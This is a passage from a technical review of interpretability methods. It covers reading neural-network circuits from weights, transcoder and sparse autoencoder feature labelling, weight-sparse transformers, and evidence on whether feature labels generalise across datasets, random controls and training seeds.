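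To address this, they cluster the examples by the connections' contributions before averaging, then find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ and test them by running each cluster's circuit on the other clusters' examples.

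## Reading the weights without looking at examples

PURE, CircuitLens and the method of Rai and colleagues all start from a set of examples, so they describe a unit's behavior only on those examples. The weights, however, are the same for every input. In a simple layered network, a unit's weights, bias and nonlinearity determine its activation for every combination of earlier activations, including combinations that no dataset contains. Anyone who knows what the earlier units detect should therefore be able to work out what the later unit detects without running the network on any examples.

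*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one text. That text doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when a Polish surname occurs. More texts might settle this, but only if they include the right cases. With the weights, a researcher can compare the two surname features directly.

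### Wheels, windows and dog heads

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to InceptionV1, the classifier behind the activation atlases. A unit in this network is connected to each earlier channel by a small grid of weights, one for each position, so the weights show both what the unit responds to and where. One unit in a fairly late layer, which the researchers call a car detector, responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. If it also depended on the road that appears in most photographs of cars, it would need strong weights from channels that detect roads.

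Another unit responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. The images that activate it most strongly would suggest the name "dog head", but a network could produce such a unit either by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they are, or by detecting left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combining them. Olah and colleagues found the second arrangement in the weights. Over three layers, the network has one set of units for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other through negative weights, and the final units receive positive weights from both.

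In a simplified version, the left-facing unit subtracts evidence for a right-facing head from evidence for a left-facing one. The right-facing unit does the reverse, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero.

| Image | Evidence for left and right | Left unit | Right unit | Both units combined | Plain sum of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
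| Head facing right | 0.3 and 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Jumbled parts | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The combined units and the plain sum behave alike on ordinary photographs but differ on a scrambled dog's face, which few photographs contain. A researcher can predict this difference from the weights, without making such an image. However, Olah and colleagues note that parts of heads also influence the final units by more direct routes, so a scrambled face might still activate those units somewhat.

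Researchers can check their reading of a unit's weights by using it to build a copy of the unit. InceptionV1 has units that detect curves at particular angles, and they receive input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid between them trace out the curve, and when the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes artificial curve detectors designed from ideas that researchers found in these weights. On synthetic curves of various sizes and angles, the artificial units respond approximately as the originals do. A serious misreading would probably have produced units that behave differently. The copy may not capture everything, though, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

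The larger obstacle appears one layer after the car detector, where InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car unit. The weight between two units is a single number. If each unit has five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them the network uses.

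### Fixed links between features

Reading weights therefore works best between units that have one meaning each, as transcoder features are meant to. Each feature has an encoder vector *e*, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector *d*, which it adds to the transcoder's output when it is active:

z_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

output = z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + b

Here *x* is the vector that enters the MLP block, z_i is the activation of feature *i*, and the b's are biases. Training penalises activity, so that few features are active at once.

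The output goes into the residual stream, and the encoder vectors of later transcoders read from that stream. On a given token, feature *i* therefore contributes to a later feature *j*

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

The activation z_i changes with the input, but the dot product in brackets is fixed once training ends. For example, a decoder vector of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an encoder vector of (2, 1, −2) have a dot product of 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0. The earlier feature then contributes 1.0 when its activation is 0.5 and 6.0 when its activation is 3.

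SAE features on either side of an MLP block have no such fixed link, because the earlier features influence the later ones through the block's neurons, and which neurons are active depends on the input. A researcher can measure this influence on one text or average it over many, but the result always depends on the texts used.

The same calculation connects features to the vocabulary. Every token has a fixed starting vector, its embedding, and the dot product of that embedding with a feature's encoder vector measures how strongly the token would activate the feature directly. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these scores a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish, so a reader can guess the feature's meaning without reading example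 text.

Dunefsky and colleagues also tried the method on a task in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Earlier work had shown that the model's eleventh MLP block is important for this task. They took the features in that block whose activations varied most over 100 such prompts and followed their fixed links back through an attention head to the first layer. The strongest links led to features whose top tokens included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. However, the researchers had used the prompts to choose the features and the head, and relied on weights alone only to trace the links.

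Fixed links describe less of the computation in a transformer than weights do in a simple layered network. A feature may depend on earlier tokens, and the weights show only what information an attention head would move from a token if it attended to that token. How strongly it attends depends on the input, and the method takes this as given. The transcoder also only approximates the original network, and it was trained on ordinary text. On a very unusual input, the links still describe what the transcoder would do, but the original network may behave differently, which weakens the claim that weights cover every possible input.

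### Nine features named blind

A researcher who has already read the texts that activate a feature may notice only the connections that fit them. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to name nine features, chosen at random from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, before reading any text. They could use any fixed weights, find the positions where a feature was most active, and trace the contributions there, but they could not see the tokens. For seven of the features, they also could not check which first-layer features were active. First-layer features often respond to a single token, so a list of active ones can reveal much of the hidden text.

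One of the two features without the stricter rule was strongly active on token 37 of a hidden text. Two first-layer features contributed from the same token, and the de-embeddings of both consisted of variants of the semicolon. A contributor at token 36 had years such as 1973 and 1966 at the top of its de-embedding, and one at token 31 had an opening bracket. Another, at token 35, was a middle-layer feature whose strongest fixed links came from two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames. The researchers guessed that the feature active on token 37 detects semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the texts, they found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

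Many of these texts also had a comma before the year, which the connections had not indicated. Someone reading the texts could reasonably have included the comma in the feature's description. When the researchers tested a citation both ways, the feature's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it. The comma made almost no difference, so the description based on the connections was better.

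The other guesses varied in accuracy.

| Guess from the connections | What the texts contained | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | As guessed | Success |
| The single word "All" | As guessed | Success |
| Reports of what someone said in an interview | As guessed | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | As guessed | Success |
| Mostly no clear meaning, sometimes Cyrillic text | As guessed | Success |
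| Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Only forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | Not offering or providing things, in general | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A wider range of local contexts | Failure |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Several subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

The transcoders were part of the problem in the "caught" case. The texts that activated the feature most strongly all used the word as a participle. The feature's activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" but 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP blocks with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had lost much of the original model's distinction between the two uses, so reading their weights could not have fully recovered it.

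The "estimated" feature was difficult to interpret because most of its input came through attention from many earlier tokens. Three hidden texts led back to first-layer features for "estimated", and other links pointed to words such as "total", "population" and "crowds". The researchers' guess fitted many of the texts with the highest activations but not those where the feature was only weakly active. The "All" feature was easier because the strongest contribution from the token itself was 3.5 and none from the context exceeded 0.23.

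Nine features are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers judged their own guesses. One success was correctly predicting that a feature would make little sense. The guesses also didn't come from weights alone, because contributions on the hidden texts showed which links to follow. Still, a guess as specific as semicolons in citations seems very unlikely to be luck.

### WeightLens

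WeightLens, the companion method to CircuitLens, also removes the hidden texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues designed it to describe transcoder features without using a dataset or having a language model write the labels. It assumes that a fixed link is meaningful only if it is far stronger than most others, and that a token which truly belongs to a feature should activate it without context. The method goes through the layers from first to last, with three steps for each feature.

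1. It takes the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token. A token becomes a candidate if its z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average, passes 4 in GPT-2 or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. It calculates the feature's fixed links from all the features in each earlier layer. If a link's z-score passes 3, the tokens that describe the earlier feature become candidates too.
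3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. It then merges different forms of the same word.

An optional extra lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely in the output, but the third step can't check these.

The third step is needed because many accidental links pass the thresholds. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If the links from one layer followed a normal distribution, about 22 of them would pass a z-score of 3 by chance. A feature in layer 20 has 20 earlier layers, so it would have over 400 accidental links. The thresholds for tokens are much stricter, and only one or two accidental links would pass them.

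Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which is active on forms of the word "all", shows how the steps work together. The tokens with the strongest direct scores are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all" and don't activate the feature. But the feature has a very strong link from a layer 18 feature whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", and these tokens describe the later feature correctly too. On the prompt "The team completed all", the layer 18 feature was the second-largest contributor, at 8.03. The embedding of "all" contributed slightly more, 8.91, although "all" was not among the tokens with the strongest direct scores.

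The check can also make a feature's description incomplete. Feature 9607 in layer 3 is active in Python code that uses matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, and also on the word "receptor". "Receptor" passes the check. "Plots" and "plotted", which come from a strongly linked feature in layer 2, fail because neither word activates the feature on its own. The link may well be real but depend on the surrounding code. WeightLens therefore keeps only "receptor" and misses a large part of what the feature does.

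Validated descriptions covered 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues judged the descriptions by their clarity and purity, as they did for CircuitLens. For some of Gemma's layers, the table compares WeightLens's descriptions with labels that a language model wrote from texts that strongly activated the features.

| Layer | Clarity: WeightLens | Clarity: labels from texts | Purity: WeightLens | Purity: labels from texts |
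|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 21 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

WeightLens had higher clarity and lower purity in all ten layers tested. Its descriptions list words that have already activated the feature, so texts containing those words will probably activate it again, which raises clarity. Purity is lower because a feature that is also active on other things, such as matplotlib code, will respond to many texts that don't fit the list. Like looking only at a feature's strongest examples, reading the weights can find one true meaning and miss the others.

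The comparison also favours easy features. Labels from texts had a clarity of 0.33 in layer 12 here but only 0.17 in the CircuitLens comparison, probably because features that respond to particular words are easier to describe by any method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that where WeightLens fails, labels from texts also tend to be poor, so inspecting texts does not handle the remaining two thirds of Gemma's features well either.

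Gemma and Llama have fewer describable features in their middle layers. Layer 12 of Gemma is the hardest to read from the weights, although only about six features are active there at a time. Most of them respond to very specific patterns of context, which can't be described with a list of tokens. Somewhat more features are describable in later layers, and in layer 21 many features link a word to a likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". GPT-2 doesn't have this dip. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the way Gemma and Llama encode a token's position, which adds further nonlinearities, but this is a guess based on only three models.

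### Strong weights that do nothing

One feature in layer 21 of Gemma is active on text about insects that live on plants, especially larvae. One of its strongest links comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages, probably through interference. Because of superposition, the features' directions in the residual stream can't all be at right angles, so nearly every pair of features has some fixed link, whether or not the network uses it. In the example of three colours in two dimensions, each colour has a link of −0.5 to each of the other two, although the colours are unrelated.

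How much a link matters depends on how active the earlier feature is when the later one, the target, is active.

| Earlier feature | Weight to the target | Average activation when the target is active | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

Someone who ranked the links by weight would name the target after A. On real inputs, B contributes 32 times as much.

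A correction with the long name of target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, multiplies each weight by an average of this kind:

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i·a_j] / E[a_j]

V_ij is the fixed weight from feature *i* to target *j*, a_i and a_j are their activations, and E is the average over all tokens in a dataset. Tokens on which the target is more active count for more. If the target's activation is 1 on one token, 3 on another, and zero elsewhere, and feature B's activations on those two tokens are 0 and 1.6, then B's weighted average is (1 × 0 + 3 × 1.6) / 4 = 1.2. Multiplying this by B's weight of 0.8 gives a TWERA of 0.96.

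TWERA brings back the dependence on data that reading the weights was meant to avoid. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that its values often differ greatly from the raw weights, so the ranking can change with the dataset. A small weight can also rank highly because the two features are often active together. The score therefore partly measures co-occurrence, as a flow between two clusters does.

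The correction also hides suppression. If an earlier feature always silences the target, the two are never active together, so the feature's TWERA is zero however large its negative weight is. In the dog-head circuit, a correction like this would discard the inhibitory links between the left-facing and right-facing units, which are the evidence that the network treats the two cases separately.

One reason to keep the raw weights is that interference can help to predict behaviour on inputs outside the dataset. If an unusual input activated feature A strongly, the weight of 3.0 would push the target up. A list of everything that could activate a unit is therefore useful for finding unexpected failures. But the link from A is a poor basis for naming the target, because the network doesn't use it on ordinary inputs. A list of what normally activates the unit is more useful for that.

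### Networks trained with few connections

Another remedy is to train a network to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few incoming and outgoing connections. Most pairs of units then have no direct weight between them, so there is none to mislead a reader.

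The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other part of the model at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit's parts and left the rest of the model intact, the model performed much worse on the task.

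One circuit closes quoted text with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The head and the two neurons together have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any examples of the task, because there are so few connections to consider.

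The researchers are less hopeful about their other two circuits, which they expect would be difficult to trace without examples. One tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, and its parts have 100 connections. The other counts how deeply lists are nested. Its main parts have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers also used examples to find all three circuits, so they have yet to show that any of them, including the quotation mark circuit, can be read from the weights alone.

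The nesting circuit nevertheless gives the best evidence that understanding the connections can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. One attention head detects opening square brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a list within a list, in which case the model closes two brackets instead of one. The average falls as the text grows, so two opening brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with none of its parts removed. They also put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list, which made the model close two brackets after the list. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may count brackets in a similar way.

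Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. The researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping the sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

To apply the method to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They gave the models text with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked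 cases show that the sparse model's signals have counterparts in the dense one, but they don't show that both models compute them in the same way.

### When a single weight matters

If a sparse network's connections are readable, we should be able to describe many of them one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to do this for weights in MLP blocks. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a collection of text, and found the places where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules, in the form of small computer programs, to describe what those places had in common. In one sparse model trained on children's stories, a weight mattered near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

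A good rule picks out only the places where the weight matters. The researchers tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. For example, suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's average prediction error by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the error 0.002 above normal, that removes 80% of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the error 0.009 above normal, that removes 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The limit on coverage excludes rules such as "any word", which would remove the whole increase without showing where the weight matters.

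| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The sparse one has over six times as many weights with a reliable description. The drop between the columns shows how easily a rule can fit the text it came from by accident, especially in the dense models. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed.

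Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested had no reliable short description. Some may serve several functions, and others may have effects too small to measure. The method also needs text to find where a weight matters. Its rules generalise to new samples of the same kind of text, but they can't show what the weight would do on inputs unlike any in the collection.

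## Whether looking at members can settle what a cluster represents

Anyone who names a cluster or unit from its members assumes that a different collection of inputs would have led to the same name. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on BERT, an early transformer language model, and found that it often failed.

### One neuron in four collections of text

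The researchers used questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They ran all 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded one vector of 768 activations from the last layer for each sentence. For a given neuron, they listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences reported historical events and began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, business card or walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each list suggests a clear name for the neuron, but none of the names fits the other lists.

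To see how common such patterns are, the researchers showed pairs of annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sets were chosen. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a neuron, some contained the strongest examples for a random direction (a random mixture of all the neurons), and the rest contained random sentences.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
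|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns they found elsewhere. But the sentences that most strongly activated the random directions shared a pattern as often as those that most strongly activated the neurons, and nothing suggests that BERT uses these directions for anything. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, although the counts of annotated sets suggest that this average comes from only a few neurons.

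Bolukbasi and colleagues think the patterns come mostly from the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within a region are often neighbours, so they resemble one another whatever the direction represents. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others took up 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. The illusion remained when the researchers removed these outliers.

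Some neurons still track the same words in every collection, but finding this out required looking at the whole range of activations in several collections. The researchers also divided each collection into five groups by how strongly a neuron was active, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one collection, between 23 and 30% of the neuron-word pairs passed this check, compared with 1.7% by chance. About 13,000 pairs, or 1.9%, passed in all four collections, and chance would produce almost none.

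Defenders of inspection can reply that the remedy is more varied data. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes this approach with an SAE feature related to hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. It compares the feature's strongest examples in a dataset of such errors with those in the text used to train the SAE, and finds the same pattern in both. Neuron 221 failed this check. GPT-5 then used the feature's description to predict how active the feature would be on 24 new cases, and its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.67. With so few cases, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.85. The new cases also came from the same dataset of errors, so they don't test whether the description holds elsewhere.

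*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) labels SAE features from two newer language models using four collections of text, and concludes that choices in the labelling procedure account for most of the variation in the scores. One comparison uses only features that are active in all four collections. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out features that someone with a single collection would never have seen.

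### What the strongest examples leave out

Varied data doesn't help much if the reader sees only the strongest examples. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens and the reader inspects the top 20, all of which are in legal citations.

| Activation | Tokens | In legal citations | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10, average 9 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| 4 to 8, average 6 | 180 | 90 | 1,080 |
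| 0 to 4, average 2 | 800 | 80 | 1,600 |

"Legal citations" fits every example the reader saw but only 19% of the tokens that activate the feature. The top 20 supply only 6% of its total activation. The name could still describe what the network uses, because later layers may ignore weak activations, but the reader can't tell from the list whether they do.

Splitting the examples before naming them, as PURE does, helps when a unit has several meanings, but PURE also starts from the 100 strongest images. A direct check is to write a label from the strongest examples and test it on weaker ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on features of Gemma-2-2B. A language model wrote each label from up to 15 of the strongest texts. Another model then used the label to sort 100 new texts, of which 50 activated the feature at various strengths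 and 50 did not activate it. For one standard type of SAE, it sorted 90% correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average score of 0.72 in a similar test on the smaller model Pythia-160M. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, and guessing would score about 0.5.

The 90% suggests that labels from the strongest examples often hold for weaker ones too. But the test makes broad labels look better than they are, because half of its texts activate the feature. In ordinary text, a feature might be active in one text out of 100. Suppose a label leads to the right answer 90% of the time for both active and inactive texts. Among 10,000 texts, it would pick out 90 of the 100 active ones and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only about 8% of the texts it picked out would activate the feature.

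*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two overly broad labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. One feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but new texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, the label did fit those titles, and only new text could show that it was wrong. Texts written from the narrower label activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. The other label, "web development instructions", failed in the same way. These two cases were picked to show the advantages of the paper's own method, so they don't show how common the problem is.

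### Good labels for an untrained network

A label can fit both strong and weak activations and still describe the text more than anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained SAEs on the activations of the original and the randomised models, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE. To test a label, Llama read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether those were the tokens that activated the feature.

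For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels scored about as well on the randomised versions as on the trained one, but for the smallest, with 70 million, they scored noticeably lower on the randomised versions. In another control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

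This last control suggests how a random network can pass. In a transformer, every occurrence of "river" normally starts from the same vector, and random layers tend to keep similar vectors close together, as Giryes and colleagues proved for simpler networks. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "river", and the label "the word river" would be correct, even if the network has learned nothing. A k-means cluster that consists of the word "in", like those in the Qwen experiment, could pass a decoy test in an untrained network for the same reason.

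A good score on an untrained network thus shows that a label can accurately describe what activates a unit without telling us anything about what training has added. It doesn't show that the labels of a trained network's features are wrong, or that the trained network has only features of this simple kind. Heap and colleagues make no such claim, and they found a difference that the scores missed. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

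H = −Σ p_t · log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that is active only on "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so most of their features probably responded to one token or a few. A well-tested label that covers many different words in a late layer is therefore better evidence of learning than a label for a single word. Entropy by itself is not enough, because it was also high in the control with new random vectors, where the labels were useless.

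Random networks do worse when the interesting properties don't correspond to particular inputs. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way a particular word or concept is rare in text.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and put random numbers in the SAE. SAE features, like transcoder features, have encoder and decoder vectors. In one version, they required each decoder vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The labels for this version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. This version also did about as well as the ordinary SAE on a test of editing facts, such as changing the model's answer for which country Paris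 is in to Japan without changing its answer for which language people speak there.

However, this control allows a good deal of learning. A cosine of 0.8 lets 36% of a direction's squared length change during training, and the encoder was free to learn which texts should activate each feature. Freezing a random encoder is the stricter control for inspection, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 in that version. The labels therefore depend on training the SAE, but hardly at all on letting its decoder directions move far from their starting points.

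Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, three of the four types of SAE found only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth found 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance. Someone who inspected these SAEs could give names to many units that match no single feature in the data. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

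Supporters of SAEs have other evidence that SAE features are easier to name than neurons. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on text it had not seen. The predictions were significantly better for the features. This answers the worry that the labels fit only the examples used to write them, but not the objection from Heap and colleagues, because neurons are often polysemantic and therefore easier to outperform than the features of a randomised network.

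### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

An SAE's features also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same block of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. In larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they compared nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

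Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the feature's label scored 0.865. Its counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Inspecting the first feature produced an accurate label, but someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have thought of such a feature.

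The network may represent country names in citations, and the second SAE may have missed them, or the first SAE may have picked out one piece of something larger. The examples fit both explanations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model uses. Overlap between seeds was higher for an older type of SAE and after longer training, and it fell as the number of features grew. Clusters have a similar problem, since Rumbelow's regions shift when the data arrive in a different order.

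One practical response is to train several SAEs and name only the features that recur. Labels may also help identify these features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), GPT-5 read only the labels of 100 features and predicted with 88% accuracy which were stable across seeds. The labels of unstable features tended to mention capital letters, punctuation or parts of words, while those of stable features more often described the function of a word or phrase in the sentence. Labels about surface form are usually the easiest to check against a list of examples, so a feature with an easily confirmed label may be among the least likely to recur.

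### A dispute in which every input was available

Three research teams have studied small networks for which neither the choice of data nor the selection of examples can be a problem, because a researcher can examine the network's response to every possible input. The networks learn to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same result as a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and must output the shuffle *ab* that results from doing *b* first and then *a*. There are 120 × 120, or 14,400, possible inputs. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles, with this way of combining them, a group.

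Each network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron adds a number determined by the first shuffle to one determined by the second, then applies ReLU. The output weights turn the activations of all the neurons into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each shuffle, such that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The "sign" representation uses single numbers, with 1 for shuffles made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The "standard" representation uses 4 by 4 matrices. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer *c*:

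score(c) = tr(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ is the matrix of a shuffle, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. For the standard representation, the score equals the number of cards that *ab* and *c* put in the same place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer one swap away scores 2.

The evidence for this account was considerable. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the scores predicted from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the real scores. The 128 hidden neurons formed clusters, with seven neurons for the sign representation, 119 for the standard one and two that were never active. The researchers could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activations. When they removed the part of the activity that carries the standard product matrix, the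 network did worse than random guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups within the group. For example, 24 of the 120 shuffles leave the card in place 1 where it is, and combining any two of them gives a shuffle that also leaves it there. The 120 shuffles divide into five sets of 24, called cosets of the subgroup, according to which place supplies the card that ends up in place 1.

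In one of their examples, a neuron combines two such divisions. One shuffle, *a*, contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when the card it brings to place 1 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The other shuffle, *b*, contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 when it sends the card in place 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If *b* sends that card to place 4 and *a* then moves it to place 1, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If *a* instead moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. The total is zero only when the combined shuffle takes the card from place 5 to place 1, so when the neuron is active, that card has ended up somewhere else. Some mismatches give a negative total, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network needs other neurons to detect them. Neurons for all 25 pairs of places provide enough information to identify any shuffle.

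Stander and colleagues examined 228 networks, each trained on shuffles of either five or six cards. For more than 99% of the neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets explained at least some of the variation in the neuron's values. For most neurons, the values were almost constant within each coset.

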